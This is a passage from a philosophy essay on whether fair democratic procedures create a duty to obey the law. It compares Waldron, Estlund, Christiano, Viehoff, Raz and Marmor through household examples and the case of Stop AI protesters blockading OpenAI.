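2. People can reasonably object to any view about justice, fairness or legitimacy.
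3. A fair majority vote gives a decision authority.

Together, the first two claims imply that no government has authority over anyone, a view called philosophical anarchism. That contradicts the third claim. Estlund admits that Waldron never states the second claim outright, but he thinks the book depends on it.

Waldron's argument depends heavily on the word "reasonably". Someone who rejects a proposal because it gives too much power to the fairies, or who rejects everything that doesn't make him king, doesn't get a veto. But suppose one of the ten residents, who is neither crazy nor vicious, thinks that a shared house should act only by consensus. If her objection counts, the vote on the rent had no authority. If it doesn't, Waldron has to explain why Ruth's opponents can reasonably dispute her view of justice but this resident can't reasonably dispute his view of voting. Eisgruber similarly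 objects that majority rule isn't neutral between rival ideas of equal respect, because it is one of them, and that most people would reject it in its unrestricted form.

Waldron answers part of this by arguing that people have to choose some procedure, even though they will disagree about which one. He is right that they need one, but that doesn't show that someone who reasonably rejects the chosen procedure has a duty to obey it.

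At a conference in 1999, Waldron gave Estlund a different answer, proposing that a duty to obey needs a justification that each person could accept, but that enforcement doesn't. The house could then make the believer in consensus pay her share, although she had no duty to pay it. Estlund replies that if the state may force people who reasonably object, it doesn't need a vote and could simply enforce whichever laws are best. He thinks the idea behind Waldron's demand for justification is that nobody is naturally anybody else's boss, and that this idea limits force as much as it limits duty. Waldron's answer would also defeat the case against the blockaders. The police could still arrest a protester who reasonably rejected majority rule, but nobody could say that she had failed in a duty to her fellow citizens.

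Estlund recommends giving up the second claim. Waldron could say that people may reasonably disagree about nearly everything, but not about whether to settle those disagreements by a fair democratic process. This is probably his best reply, but Waldron repeatedly warns against dismissing the views of conscientious opponents, and he would now have to dismiss some himself. And if one principle is beyond reasonable dispute, there may be others. A member of Stop AI could suggest that no company may gamble with everybody's life, and ask why that is more disputable than majority rule.

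But accepting philosophical anarchism wouldn't help Stop AI much. The group wants the government to ban artificial general intelligence, and if no government has authority, the ban would have no more authority over OpenAI than trespass law has over the protesters. The protesters could still say that OpenAI has a moral duty not to endanger people, whatever the law is.

### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund's other objection concerns the third claim. Like Viehoff, he points out that tossing a coin would be as fair as voting. Yet nobody, including Waldron, thinks legislatures should make laws that way. So fairness alone can't explain why a vote is better, and Estlund concludes that it can't be what gives laws their authority either. He thinks fairness gives people only very weak reasons to comply when they believe the result is wrong.

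Waldron had anticipated this in *The Dignity of Legislation*, also from 1999, where he compares majority rule with a lottery, like drawing one resident's slip from a hat. He says majority rule gives each person a greater chance of determining the outcome.

Waldron doesn't give the calculation, but Estlund supplies it in a note. A voter is decisive when all the others are tied. Suppose there are three voters, and each of the other two is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the other. There are four equally likely combinations (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), and two of them are ties, so the third voter has a 1/2 chance of deciding the matter. With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways, of which six are ties, so the chance is 6/16, or 3/8. For any odd number of voters $n$, it is

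$$\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\Big/\,2^{\,n-1}.$$

In the lottery, a voter decides the matter only if her own slip comes out, so her chance is $1/n$.

| Number of voters | Chance of deciding a majority vote | Chance of deciding the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 3/8 | 1/5 |
| 101 | about 8% | about 1% |

The gap widens in relative terms as the numbers grow. But the calculation assumes nobody knows which way the others lean. If there are 101 voters and each of the others has a 70 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance that the others tie falls to about 1 in 77,000, while the lottery still gives every voter 1 in 101. Waldron could reply that even odds are the right assumption for measuring what a rule gives people before anyone knows their opinions. But the person he most needs to persuade is someone who knows she belongs to a small minority, and she would have a better chance of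 deciding the matter in the lottery.

Estlund accepts the arithmetic but asks why the chance of being decisive should matter. A coin toss gives nobody any chance of being decisive, yet it seems fair, because everyone has the same chance of getting the result they want. It doesn't seem to disrespect anyone either. So if Waldron thinks people should have the greatest equal chance of being decisive, he needs a further reason. He would also have to explain why he wants large, diverse legislatures rather than tiny ones, since each member's chance falls from 1/2 to 3/8 when an assembly grows from three members to five.

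The point about size is a bigger problem for Waldron's defense of large assemblies than for his defense of equal votes for citizens, because a country can't shrink its electorate without taking the vote away from somebody. Waldron also has a better answer about respect than Estlund allows. Flipping a coin treats ten opinions equally by ignoring all of them. People who have argued for a week about what is just want their opinions to affect the result, and a vote lets those opinions count equally. Latham-Gambi similarly says that choosing at random isn't unfair, but that it isn't a way for a community to act together.

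Estlund anticipates this too. He thinks that if Waldron values the vote because it respects people's capacity to judge, Waldron no longer relies on fairness alone and is moving towards Estlund's own theory, on which democratic decisions bind partly because the procedure tends to make good ones. Waldron needn't go that far. Ruth might want a say in the rent because it is her home, even if a coin toss were just as likely to find the just answer. But Waldron does have to add something to fairness, and the case for obedience is then only as strong as the value of having that say.

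### Disagreement about facts and probabilities

Waldron's usual examples are disputes about rights, such as abortion and affirmative action. The dispute about AI is partly about facts, including how likely advanced systems are to kill people, and experts' estimates of that likelihood differ widely. Much of his argument still seems to apply. Claiming to be right doesn't settle a dispute about probabilities, just as it doesn't settle one about rent. Honest people can read thin evidence differently, and a country may need one policy before they agree.

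But equal respect may not require giving everyone's opinion equal weight on a technical question. A doctor doesn't insult a patient's friends by not letting them vote on the dose. Waldron could say that people also disagree about whom to trust, as Owen's housemates might have disagreed about trusting him if he had been a plumber. That disagreement is a good reason not to hand the decision to one group of experts, but it doesn't show that a majority is likely to get the probability right.

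Some people defend majority rule by arguing that majorities are likely to be right. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if three people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, a majority of them has a 64.8 per cent chance. Larger groups do better. But if the average person is more likely to be wrong than right, majorities do worse than individuals, and larger groups do worse still. Nobody knows whether the average person is more likely to be right or wrong on a new question about AI. Waldron distrusts this defence of majorities, at least when judges use it, because the losers will deny that the people who outvoted them were competent. His own argument from respect doesn't depend on the majority being competent, so it holds even if the public is often wrong about AI.

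Even agreement on the facts wouldn't settle the policy. Suppose everyone agreed that building some AI system carried a 1 per cent risk of killing everybody. They would still have to decide whether any benefit could justify that risk and whether a company may impose it on people who haven't agreed to it. Those are questions about justice, so Waldron's argument applies to them just as it does to abortion.

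Waldron notes that people may think majority decision fair because today's losers can win next time. That reason looks weaker here, because if the protesters are right about AI, there may be no next time. Waldron's formal argument doesn't depend on losers getting another chance, but many people probably accept majority rule partly because they expect one.

Waldron also assumes that people can still reasonably disagree about the truth. If the evidence that AI would kill everyone became too strong to reasonably deny, his argument would no longer bind protesters to a majority decision to keep building it. But by then most voters would presumably see the danger too, so the protesters could expect to win the vote.

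## When does democratic authority give out? Christiano's argument

Ruth keeps bringing up the rent at house meetings, and the others get tired of it. They vote nine to one to bar her from voting at the next two meetings. All ten votes, including Ruth's, counted equally and were tallied correctly. Nearly everyone would say this decision doesn't bind her, but if equal votes made the decision about rent binding, it is hard to see at first why this one is different.

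The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people should obey a democracy's decisions because making decisions democratically treats everyone as an equal. When a decision plainly treats somebody as less than an equal, that reason for obeying it disappears. He made the argument in an article, *The authority of democracy* (2004), and at greater length in a book, *The Constitution of Equality* (2008).

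### Why everyone should have an equal say

Christiano starts from the idea of a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's most important interests depend on nearly all of everyone else's. People in the same country usually share such a world, because the same laws, courts, schools and public services shape their lives. This gives them roughly equal stakes in what the country decides.

Equal stakes matter because an equal vote isn't always fair. If Ruth's sister stays for the weekend, she has no claim to an equal vote on next year's lease. Christiano acknowledges that the idea is inexact. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he guesses that it fits 80 to 90 per cent of the population in many countries, and he says people can also have equal stakes without sharing a common world.

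Christiano thinks a society should advance the interests of all its members equally. As Mladenović (2015) reconstructs his argument in *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice*, all human beings have the same moral status because they can recognise and create things of value, and justice requires treating like cases alike. Christiano has to assume that people don't differ in any relevant way, at least before they grow up and show their talents. Mladenović points out that a violinist can be rich and famous at five. But a talent that seems to justify paying her for concerts hardly seems to justify giving her interests more weight in making laws.

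People who agree that everyone's interests count equally will still disagree about what that requires, as the residents did about rent. Waldron stresses that such disagreements can be honest. Christiano adds that people are biased. They understand their own lives better than other people's, and easily mistake what suits them for what is fair. A resident who works nights may sincerely believe that a fair house is silent until noon. If he wrote the rules alone, the others would suffer even though he meant well.

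So each person has an interest in having a say, to correct for everyone else's bias. Christiano thinks people also need to feel at home in their society, which is hard if its rules make no sense to them, and need others to recognise them as equals.

A ruler can't satisfy these interests by treating people as equals in secret. Mladenović retells Christiano's example of a debtor who pays on time, straight into the creditor's bank account, but doesn't tell him. The creditor has so many transactions that day that he doesn't notice. He has his money, but he lacks something he would have had if the debtor had handed him the cash. Much more is missing in politics, because people who can't check how their rulers treat them have good reason to suspect bias. Christiano concludes that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can see, even if not everyone notices. He calls this principle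 public equality.

An equal vote meets this requirement. A low-paid resident may never believe that equal rent treats him as an equal, but he can see that his vote counted for as much as anyone's. The philosopher Richard Arneson suggested that an autocracy would also achieve public equality if its decisions were just. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), Christiano replies that the people excluded from making those decisions would have good reason to think their interests counted for less.

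The duty to obey follows from this. Equal votes let people who disagree visibly treat each other as equals, so anyone who ignores the result because she disagrees with it treats the others as her inferiors. If Ruth bills the house by income, she acts as if she may ignore nine people's judgement while they may not ignore hers. This would be true whatever they had voted for, so her reason to obey is content-independent.

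Viehoff's objection that a dissenter needn't think highly of her own opinion applies here too, but Christiano can reply that the others can all see she overrode their votes, whatever she thinks of her own opinion. This reply has an odd consequence for civil disobedience, because acting in the open, which people usually count in a protester's favour, also makes it easier to see that she has overridden the others.

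### When a law loses its authority

The same principle explains why Ruth can ignore the vote to exclude her. The residents should obey the house's decisions because the process visibly treats them all as equals. The others have used that process to publicly take away Ruth's equal standing, so she has no such reason to obey. Christiano calls this an undercutting consideration, a fact that removes a decision's authority because the decision violates the principle that gave it authority.

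A countervailing consideration may outweigh the authority but doesn't remove it. Suppose the house votes to keep the gate locked after midnight, and at one in the morning Owen unlocks it for an ambulance. He is right to do so, but there is nothing wrong with the rule. He should lock the gate again when the ambulance has gone, and it would have been wrong to open it to fetch a pizza. Ruth doesn't need an emergency and can turn up at the next meeting and raise her hand with the others just because she wants to.

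The difference matters to protesters because anyone who relies on a countervailing consideration has to show that it is strong enough. Owen's worry about the drain was one, but it wasn't strong enough. Most of the reasons protesters give, including perhaps the risk of human extinction, look more like the ambulance than like Ruth's lost vote.

Christiano thinks a law loses its authority if it clearly violates the core of people's democratic rights, for example by taking the vote away from some sane adults. He thinks the same of a law that clearly violates the core of their liberal rights, which are freedom of conscience, expression and association, and the freedom to run one's private life. These rights protect the same interests as the vote. A majority that told everyone what to believe would be imposing its biases, and people who believed something else could hardly feel at home.

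A majority can't outweigh these rights, however large it is. As Ten (2011) explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, Christiano compares people in pairs. One woman's interest in practising her religion outweighs one neighbour's interest in living among people who share his religion. A million neighbours like him still don't outweigh her interest, because it is compared with only one of theirs at a time.

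Christiano deliberately keeps the list of rights short. Public equality covers only what people who disagree about justice can all recognise as equal treatment. Like Waldron, he doesn't make a law's authority depend on disputed judgements about justice. So a democracy can pass seriously unjust laws that its citizens ought to obey.

When a law loses its authority, people are free to ignore only that law. If Congress took the vote away from members of one religion, Americans would have no duty to respect that decision, but they would still have to pay their taxes. They might have practical reasons to go along with the bad law for a while, such as avoiding wider disorder. Christiano thinks only the most severe, widespread and unavoidable violations would destroy a democracy's authority altogether.

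The AI protesters would struggle to identify a violation of this kind. They can vote, publish and organise, and the police offered to let them keep protesting on the pavement outside OpenAI.

### Poverty and the duty to obey

Christiano also thinks a democracy must guarantee its citizens an economic minimum, because people with almost nothing can't make much use of their rights. Citizens can disregard a law that takes away somebody's vote, but when people go hungry there is usually no single law to disregard. So Christiano says that failing to guarantee the minimum weakens the assembly's authority in general. In a passage that Ten quotes, he says people below the minimum need not treat the assembly as having "as extensive a right to rule" as others must.

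Ten finds it unclear whether poverty weakens everyone's duty to obey or only that of the poor. He thinks it should weaken everyone's, since a law that took away one group's vote would lose its authority for all citizens. If poverty weakens only the duty of the poor, a well-paid programmer who blocks a door can't appeal to other people's poverty. If it weakens everyone's duty, hers is weaker, but so is the duty of OpenAI's managers to obey any law that regulates them.

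Ten also asks why Christiano treats money differently from education, which people also need to use their rights. If he treated them alike, more and more bad policies would weaken democratic authority. Brettschneider (2011), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, objects that people reasonably disagree about whether a country has secured the minimum and which policies would secure it. A failure that people can't agree on fits awkwardly with a principle about what everyone can see.

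### Does a law without authority deserve any obedience?

Brettschneider disagrees with Christiano mainly about laws that violate public equality. He agrees that courts may strike such laws down, but thinks citizens have some duty to obey even these laws, because an elected assembly passed them. When citizens rightly break one, a stronger duty has outweighed the duty to obey. He compares this to breaking a promise in order to help at an accident.

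Brettschneider finds support in civil disobedience. John Rawls and Martin Luther King both held that people who rightly break an unjust law should accept their punishment. He thinks that accepting it shows some respect for the particular law they broke, as well as for the legal system.

He also suspects that Christiano contradicts himself. Christiano says democratic decision-making is valuable in itself, not only because of its results. But if a bad enough result completely destroys a decision's authority, perhaps that authority always depended on results.

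Christiano replies that something can be valuable in itself but only under certain conditions. Pleasure, for example, is usually valuable in itself, yet many people see no value in a sadist's pleasure. Likewise, a fair vote can be valuable in itself except when the majority uses it to deny that someone is an equal.

He also gives a counterexample, and Ruth's exclusion is a household version of it. Suppose a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. She loses very little, since her vote was one among millions. If the ban has real weight because it was passed democratically, that weight could easily be greater than her loss, and she would have a duty to accept the ban. Christiano thinks she plainly has no such duty.

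Brettschneider could say that denying someone's equality is a grave wrong even when she loses little by it. That seems right. But he also says that the duty to obey a democratic law sometimes outweighs the values behind democracy, so he would need to explain why it doesn't outweigh them here. Christiano's view handles the case more easily.

They also differ on why a protester should accept punishment. Christiano thinks that accepting it shows good faith and respect for law in general, even if she had no duty to obey the particular law she broke. He adds that King is a poor example for Brettschneider, because the laws King opposed weren't very democratic. Kaufmyn's statement that she was willing to accept the consequences fits either explanation. The dispute would matter more to her case if trespass law violated public equality. It presumably doesn't, so both philosophers would say the law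 had authority and ask whether anything outweighed it.

### Groups that always lose

Public equality can fail even when no law takes away anybody's rights. Suppose six of the ten residents belong to the same strict religion and vote together on food, noise, guests and holidays. The six vote for what they sincerely believe is right, but the other four lose every time, so their votes make no difference.

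Christiano calls a group like this a persistent minority, meaning a group of significant size that never or almost never gets its way. This usually happens because the society is divided into groups with very little in common, and the largest can win without compromising. He argues that members of a persistent minority are harmed in the same ways as people who have no vote. They can't correct for the majority's bias, feel at home, or have the standing of equals, so the majority's decisions lose their authority. He would give the group some self-government (in the house, the four might have their own kitchen) or strong rights of consultation.

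Ruth isn't in that position, even if she loses on rent every year. Some of the people who outvote her on rent may side with her about guests, and others about heating. Ten explains that persistent minorities don't arise where people's interests divide them differently on different issues, because those who lose on one issue can join the majority on another. They can arise when religion, ethnicity or wealth puts people on the same side of nearly every question.

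The AI protesters look much more like Ruth. People who want to stop AI disagree with each other about taxes and schools, and win some of those arguments. If the poll the Stop AI organiser cited is right, they may not even be in the minority on AI.

A persistent minority lacks influence across the whole range of decisions. A protester doesn't lack that influence just because she cares only about AI, even if she expects it to kill everyone and getting her way on other issues is no consolation. Otherwise any group could escape its duty to obey by caring enough about a single question. Opponents of abortion who see it as mass killing could claim the same exemption, and so could people who think that slowing AI down will lead to millions of deaths.

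### Do results matter after all?

Ten thinks persistent minorities are a problem for Christiano's whole theory. Christiano says that a fair procedure gives decisions authority even when their results are unjust. But in the book he also proposes a "minimum outcome standard", on which a group suffers injustice if its interests fall below some threshold. That is a test of results, and Ten asks why it should protect only persistent minorities. A democracy may treat desperate migrants worse than it treats a persistent minority, and it may pass savage sentences because voters believe myths about crime. A persistent minority may exist only because of how people's interests happen to cluster, and its members can vote and speak as freely as anyone else.

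Christiano answers that the existence of a persistent minority violates public equality because its members can't affect what the society decides. He says that every significant group needs "some minimum of input". In his view, a democracy keeps its authority despite major injustices that fall short of public inequality. In the 2015 article, he says people can judge a democratic decision by its results, specifically whether it protects the vote, liberal rights and the economic minimum, because everyone can apply these standards in public. He rejects only tests of authority that depend on disputed ideas of justice.

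This is a good reply, though it fits badly with the threshold in the book. If influence is what matters, Christiano should measure how often a group affects decisions rather than how well its members' interests fare. He can still say that the four residents have no duty to obey, because they have no influence. But this does little to help protesters who argue that a policy is terribly unjust, since such a policy can still have authority.

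Christiano also denies that someone else should automatically take over when a democracy violates public equality. He cites statistical studies as evidence that robust democracies protect basic rights much better than authoritarian states do. He argues that if a majority might abuse its power, it is hard to see how giving power to a minority would reliably help. He is writing about forms of government, but his argument, like Waldron's point about judges, also counts against protesters who want to decide instead of the majority.

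### People who never had a vote

In *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In* (2011), the philosopher Cindy Holder asks how Christiano's argument applies to people whom a state absorbed by force. She discusses the Saanich First Nations, indigenous communities whose territory includes her Canadian university. Canadian law integrated indigenous peoples in ways that weakened them, for example by taking children from their families and, in British Columbia, by making the potlatch ceremony a crime. Christiano describes most indigenous peoples in countries like Canada as persistent minorities. Holder thinks this description leaves out the worst part, which is that the Saanich share a common world with settlers only because governments forced them to. She doubts that settlers can use a connection created by a wrong to demand an equal say over Saanich land.

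Christiano replies that conquest is a clear violation of public equality, and that the remedies he proposes, self-government and consultation, match those in international law. He concedes that his theory doesn't explain how to right past wrongs, but thinks it is more urgent to treat people justly now. If Holder is right, the Saanich have no duty to respect the decisions of Canada's institutions. Her argument doesn't help most protesters in San Francisco, because they don't belong to a conquered people.

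Holder also asks what outsiders owe to another democracy. In 2008 even Canadians who thought John McCain would do the job better accepted Barack Obama as the American president. Holder thinks refusing would have treated Americans as less capable of deciding for themselves than other nations. Christiano agrees that outsiders should respect the decisions of a reasonably democratic society, because those decisions reflect its members' interests, which matter as much as the outsiders' own.

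Suppose a woman flies from London to San Francisco to sit in an AI company's doorway. She had no vote in the United States, so nobody can accuse her of breaking a bargain after losing a vote, as Singer would accuse Owen. But she still has a reason to respect American law. Similarly, Ruth's sister had no vote about parking, but if she chained the gate during her weekend visit, all ten residents could complain that she had overruled them in their own home. The sister would have less excuse than Owen, who has to live with the drain.

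The case would be different if the sister lived next door and the drain ran under her cellar, because the decision would affect her home and she would have had no say in it. A review of Christiano's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point about countries. The decisions of powerful states deeply affect people elsewhere, who often suffer from the biases of those states' citizens and officials. The reviewer thinks Christiano's own premises lead to a democratic world state.

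Christiano accepts some of this. He regards a global political community as the ultimate aim, and says Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans ought to have some say in what happens in the United States. But he thinks they should for now have that say through negotiations between governments, as long as the governments represent their people and don't take unfair advantage of each other.

So if the woman from London fears that an American company will kill people in Britain, she has a complaint that American protesters don't have, and her duty to respect American decisions is presumably weaker than theirs. Christiano would probably tell her to try her own government first. That is reasonable advice for someone from Britain, but of little use to someone from a dictatorship, whose government doesn't represent her, or from a country too weak to influence the US government.

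An American protester might also appeal to the interests of people abroad. Holder thinks citizens' duty to obey their own democracy ends when its decisions fail to respect another society's equal right to govern itself. But the protester would have to show more than that American decisions affect other countries. Holder notes that easy access to handguns in the United States makes them harder for Canada to control, yet few people would say that this alone entitles an American to blockade a gun shop.

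## Can a fair procedure by itself create a duty to obey?

Nadia is walking home at two in the morning and saves three minutes by crossing the private forecourt of an office building. Years ago the owner put up a "No entry" sign to stop people parking there, and the elected city council has made it an offence to walk past such a sign. The building is empty, Nadia damages nothing, and nobody will ever know she was there. The owner wouldn't mind her crossing.

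If people have a duty to obey democratic law simply because it is democratic, Nadia has done something slightly wrong, though many people would say she hasn't. Owen and Ruth were easier to criticise because Owen took control of a shared yard and Ruth would have taken control of a shared rent. Nadia controls nothing, so her case helps show whether the duty comes from the vote itself or from what people do to each other when they ignore it.

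Singer, Waldron and Christiano would all find it hard to say whom she has wronged. On Singer's argument, she is a little like the resident who didn't pay her £20, except that nobody has to make up the difference. Waldron could say that she ignored the judgement of the people who voted for the rule, but she has no quarrel with the rule and isn't trying to replace it. Christiano's principle is about treating people as equals in ways they can see, and nobody sees her. He could still say that she acts as if the rule were only for other people, which may be a fault in her attitude but doesn't seem to injure anyone.

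### A right to decide and a duty to obey

The council may have had every right to make its rule even if Nadia had no duty to follow it. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2008) distinguishes authority from legitimacy. A state has authority if it can morally require people to do things by commanding them. It has legitimacy if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. Enforcement can be fair even when the person penalized did nothing wrong. For example, if a driver pays for parking but her ticket blows off the dashboard, the warden who fines her has acted properly.

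Someone can think that democracy is the best form of government and still deny that anyone has a duty to obey it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* points out. Viehoff imagines a follower of Hobbes who wants democracy because only it treats citizens with equal respect, but thinks people should obey because somebody has to keep order. On this view, people would owe a competent king just as much obedience. This position is consistent, so the objection from democracy needs a further argument that leads from equality to obedience.

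Christiano argues that people show respect for their fellow citizens' judgement by treating the result of a vote as binding. Viehoff asks what they would be respecting. If it is people's capacity to judge, the natural way to respect that is to let people speak, learn and run their own lives, and perhaps to give them a vote. A man can respect his sister's capacity to judge without treating her advice about his career as an instruction.

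A duty to respect each other's judgements as correct probably can't explain the duty to obey, because that duty matters most to those who voted against a law they think is mistaken, and they can't sincerely treat the majority as right. Viehoff adds that if they had to treat the majority as right, they would also have to stop campaigning for repeal, which no democrat wants.

The remaining possibility is that a binding vote serves people's autonomy by letting each of them shape the life they share, as they want to. Viehoff replies that they lose more autonomy than they gain. Nadia gets one vote among perhaps half a million on where everyone else may walk, but gives up the decision about where she walks herself.

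This last reply works well for rules about how people run their own lives, but it is less convincing for things they share. Owen never had sole control of the yard, so he didn't give up much when he accepted one vote in ten. Nobody has sole control over whether a country builds dangerous technology either. Still, Viehoff seems right that respecting other people's opinions doesn't usually involve doing what they say.

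### Viehoff on avoiding subjection

Viehoff does think that democratic decisions can bind people, and he begins his explanation with friendship and marriage. A husband and wife may care about each other equally and have the same rights, but they are not equals if one earns far more and gets their way because the other couldn't afford to leave. Equals refuse to use such advantages, even for good ends. If the richer spouse uses that power to insist on a fair division of the housework, the division is just, but the marriage is still less equal than it should be.

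Viehoff calls the condition that equals avoid "subjection", and he thinks fellow citizens should avoid it too. His argument for obedience goes roughly like this:

1. Citizens disagree about which rules to have, but they need common rules.
2. They could let the strongest among them impose the rules, but then the others would be subject to the strongest.
3. If they all gave up using their strength and simply followed their own opinions, they would have no common rules.
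4. They can have common rules without subjection only if they follow the results of a procedure that gives them equal control.

On Viehoff's account, people obey to avoid ruling over each other. To do this, they have to treat the democratic result, rather than their own view of the matter, as their reason to act, but they need not treat anyone's opinion as an instruction. Viehoff accepts that a coin toss or an impartial arbitrator could bind them in the same way.

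Viehoff argues that the need for common rules isn't enough to create a duty to obey without an appeal to equality. Imagine a tax code identical to the existing one except that it exempts one particular taxpayer. She can move the whole country to this alternative by not paying. Everyone else's taxes stay the same, so the system doesn't collapse. If the alternative is slightly better and only results matter, she ought not to pay. Viehoff thinks this is a problem because she would be using a power that others probably lack to settle a matter that they should all settle together.

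Niko Kolodny's *Rule Over None*, a related pair of papers published in the same year, defends democracy as part of a society in which nobody ranks above anybody else. He is mainly concerned with lasting relations between superiors and inferiors, such as a lord and his servants. This focus makes Nadia's case look even less important, since one shortcut hardly makes her anyone's superior. It also suggests that a single blockade matters less than a settled practice in which people who can shut a building decide what happens inside it.

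It is also hard to say what Nadia did wrong on Viehoff's account. Anyone passing could have crossed the forecourt, and she decided nothing for anyone else. The case would be different if she had a pass to a gate the public couldn't use. But Viehoff also warns against judging disobedience one case at a time, because people who are ready to disobey whenever they think best threaten equality even if they never disobey. He asks whether a general rule permitting disobedience in certain circumstances would do enough good to make up for that threat. A rule permitting harmless shortcuts would do very little good, though it would hardly threaten anyone.

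His account is much firmer about people who use their power to overrule others. Owen's chain and a blockade that actually stops a company's work are clear examples. A just aim doesn't change this, because equals give up using such power even for just aims. The point also applies to companies. Viehoff mentions corporate leaders among the few people who might be able to coerce large numbers of others, and thinks it would matter a great deal if they had no moral reason to obey democratic laws.

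Viehoff accepts that democratic decisions lose this kind of authority in some circumstances. Political power may be shared too unequally, though he thinks imperfect democracies can still have some authority. The procedure may be so unlikely to reach good decisions that obeying it would sacrifice too much justice. Or citizens may vote only for their own benefit, and so lack the concern for one another that makes equality worth protecting. A protester might appeal to any of these failures, but she would need to show that the system works this way, and a single terrible decision about AI wouldn't be enough to show that.

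### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that a directive has authority over someone if she is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following it than by following her own judgement. He calls this the normal justification thesis. For example, a driver already has reason not to kill anyone, and she will probably drive more safely if she keeps to the posted speed limit than if she works out a speed for herself on every road.

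An authority can pass the test because it knows more than the people it directs, or because it is better placed to coordinate them. Either way, the same law may bind one person and not another. A rule about handling chemicals might bind a beginner but not an experienced chemist, because it adds nothing to the chemist's own judgement. Viehoff says most theorists of authority agree that no existing state has authority over everyone on every subject it makes laws about. He calls the cases where a state lacks authority "authority gaps".

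Nadia's walk falls into one of these gaps. She can see that the forecourt is empty, and walking round it wouldn't help her do anything she already has reason to do. If there were an unlit pit in the middle, the people who put up the sign would know something she didn't, and she ought to keep out.

A protester who knows a lot about AI might like this test, because she may judge the danger better than Congress does. But the test depends on how good her judgement actually is, and confidence doesn't guarantee good judgement. If she overrates her judgement, the law may bind her without her realising it.

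Critics often complain that Raz's test doesn't consider who gives the directive. Waldron asked why Congress isn't under the authority of the Conference of Catholic Bishops, if the bishops' proposals for welfare reform are regularly fairer than its own. *The Authority of Law in the Circumstances of Politics* (2007), which defends Raz against Waldron, reports Raz's answer that the American constitution prevents Congress from recognising any such authority. That may answer the objection for Congress, but the constitution doesn't stop an ordinary citizen from following the bishops.

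The article also suggests how Raz could accommodate democracy. Often several policies are morally acceptable, and people need to settle on one. If they accept a fair procedure for choosing, they will do better by following its choice than by each pursuing their own favourite. An imperfect procedure can still have authority, as can an arbitrator who gets one ruling in a hundred wrong, although a ruling that is unjust enough may not bind anyone. The AI protesters would say that letting companies risk everyone's life isn't one of the acceptable policies. If they are right, a vote to allow it has no authority on Raz's test, however fair the vote was.

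### Marmor's two exceptions

In *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, Andrei Marmor accepts Raz's test but thinks fairness is also part of legitimacy. He describes a father, George, who books a skiing holiday for himself and his teenage daughter, Sarah, without asking her. It is a good choice for her, but she can reasonably complain that he didn't consult her. Yet it would be irrational of her to refuse a holiday she will enjoy just for that reason. So fairness usually affects whether people can complain about a decision, but doesn't give them a reason to follow it.

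Marmor allows two exceptions. The first is that people should support just institutions, and sometimes they have to obey a mistaken decision to do so. This reason depends on whether obedience helps the institution. If someone can disobey a mistaken rule without anybody knowing, Marmor doesn't see how the duty to support just institutions could count against disobeying. On that view Nadia is free to cross, at least if the council's rule is mistaken in applying to her. The AI blockades are the opposite case, because the protesters publish the time and place and hope people will watch.

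The second exception is for questions whose right answer nobody can find. If two candidates for a job are equally good, a fair choice between them is the right choice, whoever gets the job. Marmor thinks some political questions come close to this, because the right answer is very hard to know or the evidence is too thin. In those cases, a fair procedure may matter more than a sound result.

The danger from advanced AI could be a question of this kind. If so, the protesters have more reason to accept a vote, because nobody can yet show who is right. Marmor would also reject the argument that the question is too important for a simple majority, because he thinks that the more important a decision is, the more careful people should be to share power over it equally.

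But Marmor warns that disagreement alone doesn't put a question into this category. And limited evidence doesn't make all choices equally good. If engineers can't tell whether a bridge will hold, that is a reason to keep people off it. The protesters can accept that nobody knows how dangerous AI is and still argue that the uncertainty favours stopping.

Marmor concludes that "fairness is not enough", because people can be content with democracy only if it generally makes sound decisions. He leaves open whether it does, since settling that question would take a great deal of evidence.

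### Estlund's case from reliability

Estlund agrees that the quality of decisions matters, but he doesn't want to hand power to whoever makes the best ones. He replies to someone who claims to know better, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He says that even if the pope knew God's will directly, it wouldn't follow that the state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. He thinks the state has to justify its power in a way that everyone can accept, leaving aside crazy or vicious objections. Reasonable people often disagree about who the experts are, so rule by experts usually fails this requirement.

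A coin toss is a fair procedure but, as Estlund argued against Waldron, hardly anyone would accept it as a way to make laws. He thinks democracy is better because it is acceptable to reasonable people and tends to get things right more often than chance.

Estlund's model is trial by jury. A jailer who thinks a prisoner is innocent shouldn't unlock the cell, and a neighbour who thinks an acquitted man is guilty shouldn't punish him. They should respect the verdict even if it is wrong. But they would have little reason to respect it if the jurors had decided by drawing lots. The verdict binds them partly because witnesses gave evidence, lawyers for both sides questioned them, and twelve people thought about what they had heard. Estlund calls this view epistemic proceduralism. He thinks he would likewise have to pay a tax somewhat higher than is just if a reasonably reliable democracy had imposed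 it.

It isn't obvious why a reliable procedure should create a duty. A friend may be very reliable about restaurants, but nobody has a duty to eat where he says. Estlund answers with what he calls normative consent. Consent doesn't count if it is given under threat, and he suggests that a refusal to consent may not count either if it is wrong to refuse. Suppose a neighbour who has often helped you asks you to spend an afternoon cleaning his garage under his direction. If it would be wrong to refuse, Estlund thinks you can't escape the neighbour's authority by refusing. Estlund thinks it would also be wrong to refuse to commit yourself to a decent system of courts and laws, because the lack of one would be a humanitarian disaster. He concludes that people have the same duty to obey as if they had agreed.

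This argument is ingenious but open to doubt. Estlund says that if you wrongly refuse to lend someone your car, he still isn't allowed to take it. Estlund thinks authority is different because it only puts people under obligations and doesn't interfere with their bodies or property. But obligations can be a heavy burden too. And if you wrongly refuse to promise to help your neighbour, you have treated him badly, but you haven't broken a promise.

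This theory is least favourable to Nadia. If it would have been wrong for her not to commit herself to obeying her city's laws, she ought to walk round. She might offer to obey except when disobedience is harmless and nobody will find out, since that would give the city nearly everything it needs. Estlund could reply that the commitment is valuable in itself, as he thinks wedding vows are. A vow of fidelity isn't worth much if it makes an exception for affairs that nobody discovers. But Nadia's exception covers only things that don't matter, so it would weaken her commitment much less.

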